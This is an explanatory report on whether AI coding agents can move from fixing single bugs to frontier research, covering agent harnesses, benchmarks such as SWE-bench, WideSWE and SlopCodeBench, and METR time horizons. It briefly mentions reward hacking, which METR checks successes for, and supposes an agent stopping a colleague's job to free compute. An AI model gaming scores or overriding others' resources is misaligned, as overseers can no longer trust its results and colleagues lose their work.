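# How far AI coding agents can handle frontier research beyond single-codebase tasks

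## What separates editing one codebase from doing research?

AI coding agents are language models that write, run and revise code with little supervision. A person gives the agent a task, such as fixing a reported bug. The agent reads the relevant files, changes them, runs the program to see whether the change worked, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two well-known examples. The companies that build these systems also want them to do research, starting with research on AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), notes that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

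Agents now pass nearly every task in the best-known test of bug fixing. This is weaker evidence about their research ability than it might seem, because bug fixing has conveniences that research mostly lacks.

### How a coding agent works

The language model inside a coding agent only produces text. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, does everything else. According to Kundel's *Codex, Behind the Harness* (2026), the harness in Codex assembles the text the model reads, offers the model tools, manages the execution of commands and carries information from one interaction to the next.

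*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle. The scaffold first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command. After a tool request, the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One of the tools in Codex keeps a plan, a list of steps that the model can revise as it learns more. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a typical sequence for a small bug: read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, run the tests again, fix a style error, run the tests once more and save the result.

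The prompt grows with each command, but a model's context window limits how much text it can handle at once, counting both input and output. Bolin writes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which may exhaust the window. To avoid this, Codex compacts the conversation once it passes a set length, replacing the accumulated text with a much shorter substitute. A quick bug fix may never require compaction, but a job of several days requires it many times. The model can no longer see whatever a compaction drops unless the agent also wrote it to a file.

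### Why a bug fix is easy to hand over

One pair of tasks will serve as the example from here on. Both concern an optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) after each batch of data. The standard optimizer for language models is AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give its rule for updating a weight $w$ at step $t$:

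$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m_t$ and $v_t$ are running averages of the gradient (the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight) and of its square. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $1-\eta\lambda$ shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

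Suppose a user reports that weights keep growing in a training library because the weight-decay factor, which should be $1 - \eta\lambda$, has a plus sign instead of a minus sign. An agent can fix this easily, partly because the report states the goal and the agent works in a private copy of the code that nobody else is changing. The agent can also check its fix automatically. With the weight set to 1, the gradient to zero, and both the learning rate $\eta$ and the decay coefficient $\lambda$ to 0.1, correct code returns 0.99 and the broken code returns 1.01. This test takes milliseconds, so the agent can try ten wrong fixes and lose little time. If an edit damages something else, one command restores the old file.

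SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of coding agents, has all of these properties by design. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its 500 problems, which come from 12 open-source Python repositories and are each built on a real issue that a maintainer has since resolved. The agent sees the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix. Its change must then make hidden tests that failed on the old code pass, without breaking those that already passed. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public leaderboard, runs every problem in its own isolated container and puts 455 of the 500 in difficulty bands under an hour.

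When the original SWE-bench appeared in late 2023, the best model solved about 2% of it. Clark's *Automating AI Research* puts Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% by May 2026. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Vals AI leaderboard with 97.0%, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. The scaffold also affects scores. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in a minimal scaffold with only a command line and 76.4% in Codex, though other settings may have differed between the runs.

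These scores need some discounting. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found material flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests pass only if the code uses a function name that the issue never mentions. OpenAI judged such problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 problems in total, so unless Vals AI repaired the tests, it passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Memorization probably explains part of this, since OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts word for word. Agents can clearly fix most bugs of this size, but the last several points of the score are poor evidence of anything more.

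### The same code, with a research question

Suppose a team has invented an optimizer and wants to know whether it trains language models better than AdamW. An agent might write the code in an hour. Answering the question takes far longer, and the agent loses the four conveniences one by one.

Comparing optimizers first requires a definition of "better." Wen and colleagues measured how much text a model must train on to reach a given loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Even with that definition, the results depended on model size and the amount of training text. The fastest optimizers in their tests, a family that includes Muon, beat AdamW by a factor of 1.4 on models of 0.1 billion parameters but by only 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Muon led when the amount of training text was modest for the model's size, but two rivals overtook it at eight times the usual amount. Semenov and colleagues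 ran a similar comparison at the same time, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), and ranked an optimizer called Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon higher. Both groups tuned extensively, and Wen and colleagues suspect that most of the disagreement comes from the amount of data per training step, which they think each group chose partly to suit its hardware. A team that wants a single answer has to decide which conditions it cares about.

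The next step is to set up the baseline, the existing method whose score a new method has to beat. Poorly chosen settings make a baseline such as the optimizer AdamW easy to beat. Many papers had claimed that their optimizers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues took a training recipe that several of those papers had used and changed only AdamW's learning rate. On a model of 100 million parameters, this made AdamW up to twice as fast, matching the claimed advantage. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine settings to tune for a fair AdamW baseline and recommends a comparable tuning budget for the new method. Trying three values of each setting in every combination would take 19,683 training runs. For AdamW and ten rivals, Wen and colleagues instead varied one setting at a time, kept the best value and repeated until nothing improved. After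 this tuning, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

When a baseline is weak, the code still runs without errors, the curves look good and the new method beats the baseline. Stopping runs early to save time can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in training, as the learning rate falls.

Chance also affects the result. Training starts from random weights and reads its data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with slightly different losses, a variation called seed noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured it over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model and found a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the final loss. Suppose the new optimizer ends 0.01 below AdamW in one run of each. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times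 0.0082$, about 0.0116, so if the noise follows a bell curve, two equally good optimizers would end at least 0.01 apart in more than a third of such comparisons. Averaging $n$ runs of each optimizer reduces the standard deviation of the difference to $0.0082\sqrt{2/n}$. For a gap of 0.01 to reach two standard deviations, the team needs six runs of each, or twelve training runs instead of two.

In another set-up, two runs might be enough. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.0027 for a 50-million-parameter model, so the same gap would be 2.6 standard deviations after one run each. The team has to repeat some runs to learn which case applies. The noise also depends on what is being measured. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a training method's average gain on a range of tasks stayed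 between 1.7 and 1.9 points across three seeds, while its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

Human researchers often don't repeat training runs with independent seeds. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which used three seeds for nearly every setting, says such repeats are uncommon in comparisons of models with a billion parameters or more. One reason is cost. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls seed noise too expensive to estimate at large scale and proposes a cheaper substitute, the variation among the last saved versions of a single run. Another reason is habit. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that its team had been ranking training recipes by differences smaller than its own noise, having never run the same recipe twice. An agent's unrepeated results are no more reliable because human researchers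 also skip this step.

Research also takes away the private copy that an agent has when it edits a codebase. Wen and colleagues trained on 128 of Google's TPU chips, and few researchers have such a machine to themselves. On a shared cluster, jobs wait in a queue, several people read the same datasets, and a full disk stops everyone's work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that large experiments mean spreading work over many machines and watching for signs of failure, and that watching a big training run can require rules of thumb and improvised repairs. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), two of four runs that differed only in their random seed diverged, meaning that the loss shot up and stayed up. Someone has to notice when this happens and work out whether the optimizer or chance caused it.

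Mistakes on such a system are hard to undo. Version control can restore deleted code, but not a week of lost computing time or a colleague's job that the agent stopped to make room for its own.

### Three demands

The optimizer question requires three abilities that the bug fix hardly tests. One is working well for a long time. Tuning, repeated runs and rankings that change late stretch the work over days or weeks, through many compactions, and an early mistake such as a mistyped setting can spoil everything built on it. Researchers often summarise progress on this ability with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

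Research also requires an agent to handle shared mutable state, meaning files, jobs, datasets, machines or settings that several agents or people can read and change at the same time. An agent working alone in a private copy can trust what it read ten minutes ago, but on a shared cluster that information may be out of date, and acting on it can damage someone else's work.

Research also requires judging whether a result is true without a test suite. In the optimizer example, this means questioning one's own positive result by asking whether the comparison was fair to AdamW, whether the gap exceeds the noise, and whether the result would hold for a larger model.

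A task can involve some of these demands without the others. Moving a company's software to a new database may take weeks of work on live systems and still end in a clear pass or fail. A mathematical proof can take months of thought, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a program can check every step.

### Verifiable tasks and open-ended research

Tasks differ most in how much judgement they demand. A task is verifiable if an automatic check can score the result against a metric fixed in advance. In open-ended research, the agent must also decide what to test, what evidence would settle the question and when to give up on an approach.

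Most real work falls somewhere between the two, and versions of the optimizer task can fall almost anywhere on that range. Making the optimizer's code run faster on a given chip without changing its output is verifiable, since a program can compare the outputs and time the runs. Clark says that easily verifiable rewards also make AI unusually well suited to designing kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's arithmetic on hardware. Reaching a set loss on a set dataset in the least time is still verifiable, but an entry can now win through a lucky random seed or through reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. If the question is whether the new optimizer beats AdamW, the researcher has to decide on the baseline and the conditions. If the question is how to make training cheaper, the researcher also has to decide whether to work on the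 optimizer at all.

How verifiable a task is depends on whether somebody has already made the choices it involves, not on how difficult it is. Wen and colleagues turned "which optimizer is best?" into a procedure that an agent could now repeat, but deciding on the procedure was much of the research. Semenov and colleagues made other defensible choices and got a different ranking. An agent's score on a benchmark of this kind measures what it can do after people have made those choices.

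### How much of AI research is coding?

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tries to list the tasks that make up AI research. The list is modeled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET's entries for computer scientists are too vague to track automation (for example, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"), so Epoch AI drew up more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

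Writing code belongs mainly under Build. Run covers monitoring training runs and fixing problems with them, keeping large clusters working, and keeping models available to users. The list also includes deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe, as an example of a task that takes "taste".

Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient for looking things up or brainstorming, and at 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads most of the work. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person approves the result, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. By this rubric, an agent that turns the report about the plus sign into a tested fix for a person to approve is at 4. One that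 suggests ideas for new optimizers for a person to choose from is at 1. Epoch AI calls the ratings subjective.

Toner and colleagues similarly separate the tasks of research engineers, such as implementing experiments, fixing bugs and collecting datasets, from those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which ideas deserve computing time. At their workshop in July 2025, engineering was among the areas where AI seemed most useful. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Chan and colleagues observed in 2026 that benchmarks still mainly covered software engineering, with less coverage of producing and ranking research ideas. Epoch AI likewise criticizes the tasks behind time-horizon estimates for leaving out work like running five projects at once "without a clear criterion for success or failure".

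How much this matters depends on what drives progress in AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the field advances mostly through methodical work: scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and scale again. On that view, agents that master the engineering could push AI forward without much originality, and Clark considers it likely that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The optimizer papers give this argument some support, because much of the work of correcting their inflated claims consisted of thousands of dull tuning runs that an agent could launch and record. But Wen and colleagues traced the inflation to unequal tuning and misleading evaluations rather than faulty code, so somebody first had to doubt a flattering result without a failing test to prompt them.

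## How well do agents handle software work larger than one issue?

A lot of ordinary software work lies between fixing one bug and testing an optimizer. A feature may require changes in several repositories, a codebase may have to move to a new version of a library, and most programs grow one request at a time. This work is bigger than a bug fix, but tests can still show whether it succeeded.

Agents do much worse at software work larger than one issue than their bug-fixing scores suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 96.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on Vals AI's September 2026 leaderboard. That same month, *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on tasks that each required changes to at least two repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42.5%, the best result among seven agents. Claude Opus 5, the leader on SWE-bench Verified, solved 35.0%. The scaffolds differed, but not enough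 to explain gaps this large.

### Changes that span repositories

In WideSWE, the agent receives one written request and a folder of related repositories as they were before human developers made the real change. Up to 20 of the repositories are there only for context, and the agent has to work out which ones to edit. Half of the 120 tasks are bug fixes and half are new features. Hidden tests check each repository that has to change, both for the new behavior and for existing behavior that should still work. A task counts as solved only if all of these repositories pass.

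This scoring rule explains part of the low score. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, got 63.6% of the individual repositories right, and two independent attempts at that rate would both succeed only about 40% of the time. But 63.6% is still far below 96.2%. The tasks may be harder, and the model may have memorized fewer of the answers because the real changes date from June 2025 or later.

In 48 of the agent's 69 failures, at least one repository passed all the tests for the new behavior while another did not. The agent overlooked a repository in 38% of the failures. For example, one request required the same feature in three programming languages for Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and the agent added it only to the Go version. In another 59%, the agent edited every repository it needed to but still made a mistake. One Sentry task required one program to send structured information about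 an error to a second program. The agent made both programs use a plain text name instead, and its own tests passed because they used plain text names too.

When Wang and colleagues reran 89 of the tasks with the same prompts but had the agent work on each repository separately, it solved 32 tasks instead of 36 and made about three times as many requests to the model. Working separately helped the agent finish changes it had previously left out, but it could no longer look at a related repository to see how the feature should behave.

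Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, put together 500 tasks of four kinds:

- In 200 tasks, the agent fixes an issue in one repository using information from another.
- In 72, the issue requires knowledge of a scientific or engineering field, such as quantum physics or bioinformatics.
- In 178, the agent adapts a codebase to a new version of a package that has changed how other programs must call it.
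- In the remaining 50, the agent starts with an empty folder and a document describing a program, and builds the whole repository.

A task of the first three kinds counts as solved only if every test passes. For the last kind, the score is the average share of tests passed. The best agent, Codex with OpenAI's March 2026 model GPT-5.4, scored 55.2%, 61.1%, 48.6% and 61.7% on the four kinds, an average of 56.7%. Despite its 61.7% score on the last kind, only 2 of the 50 repositories passed all their tests, and no other agent in the study got more than four to do so.

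That run used a prompt that encouraged the agent to search the web. With the default prompt, the average was 48.5%, and most of the difference came from the scientific tasks. Searching can also mislead the agent. In one case, an agent assumed without good reason that it had a newer version of Django, a web framework, and used a method that did not fit the repository's older tests.

### Whole releases and long assignments

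*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can make all the changes between one release of a program and the next. The agent receives the code of the earlier release, the release notes for the next one, and the text of any issues or pull requests (proposed bundles of changes) that the notes link to. The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects. On average, the developers' own changes touched 21 files, and the agent's result must pass all of a task's 874 tests.

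The best score is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Its text gives the best score as 25%, or 12 tasks, for GPT-5.4, but its results table lists GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, at 39.6% in one scaffold and 4.2% in another. A score of 39.6% would mean 19 solved tasks, yet the paper also reports that about 64% of the tasks were not solved by any combination of model and scaffold, which leaves only about 17. One of these numbers must be wrong or out of date. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around 25% runs from 15% to 39%.

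Agents do worse on larger tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single issue, but at most 22.9% of SWE-EVO, where each task covers a software release. The releases that no agent completed were linked to an average of 14.8 pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group.

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has only 20 tasks, but they would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes each on average. The agent gets a requirements document and a starting codebase, which may be empty, and hidden tests check whether it has met the new requirements and kept the existing behavior working. In February 2026 the best pass rate was 16.7%, which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both reached in Claude Code. This pass rate is a poor guide to how agents handle long assignments in general, because the researchers tried their candidate tasks, mostly university programming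 assignments, on Codex and discarded the many that it handled well.

On average, every agent passed over 98% of the checks that existing behavior still worked, but agents failed at least one of these checks in 12% to 30% of runs, depending on the agent.

Agents can often make a long change to a single repository if the change is clearly described. The DeepSWE benchmark consists of new problems that people wrote for real repositories, such as adding a step size to the array slices of a small programming language. The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. These were the two leading models on the benchmark when the article was written.

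### When each request builds on the last

Most programs grow through a series of requests, and a choice that suits the first can cause trouble at the third. Suppose a team asks an agent to extend its training library in three steps:

1. At every training step, the optimizer should multiply each weight by the weight-decay factor, $1-\eta\lambda$. The learning rate $\eta$ is constant, so the agent calculates this factor once, at the start, and stores it. The one-step test from the earlier bug fix, with $\eta$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1, returns 0.99, as it should.
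2. The training log should show the decay factor. The agent prints the stored number, and the test finds 0.99 in the log.
3. The learning rate should halve after 1,000 steps. The agent halves $\eta$ in the part of the formula that uses the gradient. The test switches weight decay off and confirms that later updates are half as large.

All three tests pass, but the first feature is now wrong. After step 1,000 the factor should be $1-0.05\times0.1=0.995$, but the library still multiplies by 0.99, so the weights decay twice as fast as they should. The log contains the same error. Rerunning the first test does not reveal the problem, because it runs only one step at the original learning rate. The agent could have avoided this by recalculating the factor at each step, but nothing in the first request gave it a reason to.

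In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a small program from a specification and then extends its own code through two to seven further specifications. Each stage is called a checkpoint, and there are 196 of them across 36 problems. The agent keeps its files between checkpoints but not its earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files, adds JavaScript and C++ at the second checkpoint, and adds three more languages at the fifth. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version has to rewrite much of it later.

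A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes the hidden tests for the new specification and all earlier ones. GPT-5.5 had the best score in the paper, 14.8%, and none of the 15 models tested solved every checkpoint of even one problem. Newer models score only slightly higher. In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the same benchmark, with 16.3%.

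In that run, GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests for the new specification at 62 checkpoints, but at 30 of these the program failed a test from an earlier checkpoint. Either the new code had broken something or the agent had never fixed an old mistake.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured whether the code itself got worse. They gave each function $f$ a "mass":

$$\text{mass}(f)=\text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

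Cyclomatic complexity (CC) counts the independent paths through a function's branches, and SLOC counts its lines of code. "Erosion" is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written repositories. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

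The evidence that this mess causes the failures is weak. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid sloppy code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-6 Astra's leading run had half as much redundant code as GPT-5.5's, and a smaller share than the average human repository, yet it solved only three more checkpoints. These measures can't detect whether a design suits the next request, so they don't capture problems like the stored decay factor in the example, which is tidy code.

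*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents on a much longer series of requests. The agent builds a web server from a specification and then receives up to 100 requests, each combining five changes such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record. After each request, a program generates new tests for the whole server's expected behavior. A run ends when the agent fails a turn. The best of the seven open-weight models tested, GLM-5, lasted an average of 6.2 turns without feedback from the tests.

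An average of 6.2 turns passed before the first failure implies that an agent has about an 86% chance of getting each turn right. This assumes the same chance $p$ on every turn, which gives an average of $p/(1-p)$ turns before the first failure, and ignores the limit of 100 requests. A score of 86% would be respectable on a benchmark of separate tasks, but it is far too low for a long project in which nobody catches the mistakes. Many of the mistakes were small. For example, agents often accepted an empty value in a required field, although the instructions ruled this out and remained in the working folder throughout.

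### How much feedback helps

Agents can repair many of these errors once someone points them out. In the scaffold OpenCode, GLM-5 lasted 4.5 turns without feedback. It lasted 10.7 turns when it could retry each turn twice but was told only that something had failed. With the same two retries, it lasted 57 turns when it also saw exactly which checks had failed and how, so the details evidently helped much more than the retries themselves.

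Feedback made a similar difference in *LongCLI-Bench*. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate rose from 16.7% to 55.0% when it could see its test results and try again twice. A human-written plan containing no code raised the rate to 58.3% in a single attempt, which took about a third of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that planning is a major weakness. An agent's success on a long task can depend heavily on information that someone else supplies, though newer models may need less of this help.

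In all of these benchmarks, someone else has written both the specification and the tests. Preparing each *LongCLI-Bench* task, including a working solution, took about 40 hours. Wang and colleagues took their tests from changes that developers had already finished, but still had to remove checks that would have rejected correct solutions, such as one that required particular wording in an error message. A team working on a new optimizer has no finished solution to take tests from. If its agent writes the tests, they may contain the same mistake as the code, as happened when the agent working on Sentry tested for plain text names.

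## How long a task can agents complete?

Another way to compare agents is by how long their tasks would take a person. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

Press reports of METR's November 2026 update put the time horizon of the best agents at about one working week. The figure is for tasks with a clear definition of success, and the agents did much worse when METR gave them work that required judgement, so it doesn't mean that an agent can do a week of research.

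### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's (2026) reanalysis of the data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times and excludes failed attempts, so successes of two and eight hours would make a task four hours long. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead.

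Next, METR runs each agent six times on every task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for reward hacking among the successes.

METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. With $t$ for the task's length in human time and $h$ for the agent's 50% horizon, the curve is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\right)}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The slope $b$ sets how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-b}$.

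An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so $0.6\,\log_2(h/t)$ must equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which makes $h/t$ about 5. The same agent has a 23% chance of completing a 160-hour task, which is two doublings beyond its 50% horizon. Each doubling multiplies the odds of success by 0.55, so they fall from 1 to 1 at 40 hours to 0.30 to 1 at 160 hours.

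A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes a person, not how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR times people who are new to each task, like freelancers in the first week of a contract, so someone who already knows the project might do the same work in much less than 40 hours.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve in 2025. His constant-hazard model assumes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. The chance of success then halves with every additional $h$ hours:

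$$p(t)=0.5^{t/h}$$

For a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the risk of failure is about 1.7% per hour, and the 80% horizon is about 13 hours instead of 8. The two models differ most on very long tasks.

| Length of task in human time | Logistic curve, $h=40$, $b=0.6$ | Constant hazard, $h=40$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 80% | 87% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 160 hours | 23% | 6% |
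| 320 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

A research project of four working weeks (160 hours) would succeed almost one time in four under the first model and one time in sixteen under the second.

The reasoning behind a constant hazard is that small errors compound. If a task takes 200 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets them all right only 13% of the time ($0.99^{200}$). At 99.9% per step, that rises to 82%. Small gains in reliability can therefore greatly lengthen the horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers some support, observing that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

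But the calculation treats every error as fatal, and agents fix many of their errors. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 200 steps rises from 13% to 82%. This is why GLM-5 lasted so much longer on StaminaBench when it could see which checks had failed. The risk can also rise during a run, because an unnoticed mistake can spoil later work and the agent may lose track of earlier decisions.

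Repeated runs are also evidence against a single constant rate. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs of the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time. So GPT-5's success depended much more on the task than on luck during the run. An agent that fails a task at its 50% horizon may well fail it again on the second and third attempts.

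These differences between tasks could explain why the success rate falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. If the chance of success halved every 10 hours on half of all tasks and every 160 hours on the other half, the agent would succeed overall on 77% of 8-hour tasks, 45% of 40-hour tasks and 25% of 160-hour tasks. These rates are close to the logistic column in the table, even though each individual task has a constant hazard.

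### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-4's time horizon, the length of task it could complete, was about 4 minutes. By August 2025, GPT-5's had passed two hours. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The measurements became less precise as horizons grew. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The next month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to a shortage of tasks that could distinguish between strong agents, since Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer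 than eight hours at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. It evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,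 and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These two numbers fit the earlier record. Starting from 12 hours in February, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours around the middle of August. That pace would also continue the acceleration that Greenblatt described. (The long-run trend was a doubling about every seven months. The four-month doubling that both press accounts attribute to METR's original chart is closer to the pace of 2025.) The agreement is still weak evidence for the exact length of the horizon, because 40 hours lies inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The case for rapid growth rests on the long series of models, whose horizons have grown from minutes to hours to days.

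The doubling time is also the more reliable of the two numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because overestimating every human time by 50% would make every horizon 50% too long but leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the measured doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

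Equal multiples of the horizon don't always represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI models and compared that with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth is thus less impressive than it looks on the chart. Recent growth is less in doubt because it took place at lengths where the relation is close to a straight line. It is not yet known whether the relation stays that way for tasks of several weeks.

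### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

The subtitle-like second half of the update's full title is that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

One reason is that four people attempting a 160-hour task would need 640 hours between them, or sixteen working weeks, to add one point to the chart. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If those estimates are too high, agents will appear to complete longer tasks than they do.

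Work that requires judgement is harder still to measure, because METR can't score it with a program. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have shown some improvement at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That bar was evidently lower than what METR's own staff would find useful. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. There are still too few judgement tasks to calculate a doubling time for them.

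### From a long horizon to research ability

A 40-hour horizon is good evidence only about verifiable tasks, such as making a training script reach a set loss in half the time. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can find out whether a new optimizer is better than AdamW. So an agent with a one-month horizon may not be able to do a month-long research project.

METR itself warns against the inference. In its original tests, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in its later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Horizons also differ between fields, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

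Even within software, a time horizon measured on one set of tasks can be a poor predictor of performance on another. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, Claude Opus 4.6 should complete about 43% of tasks that take 1,000 minutes. It completed 16.7% of tasks on LongCLI-Bench, where the average task takes longer than that. Even with a horizon of 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the predicted rate is 27%. Part of the difference is probably because LongCLI-Bench's tasks were deliberately chosen to be harder, but every benchmark involves choices like that.

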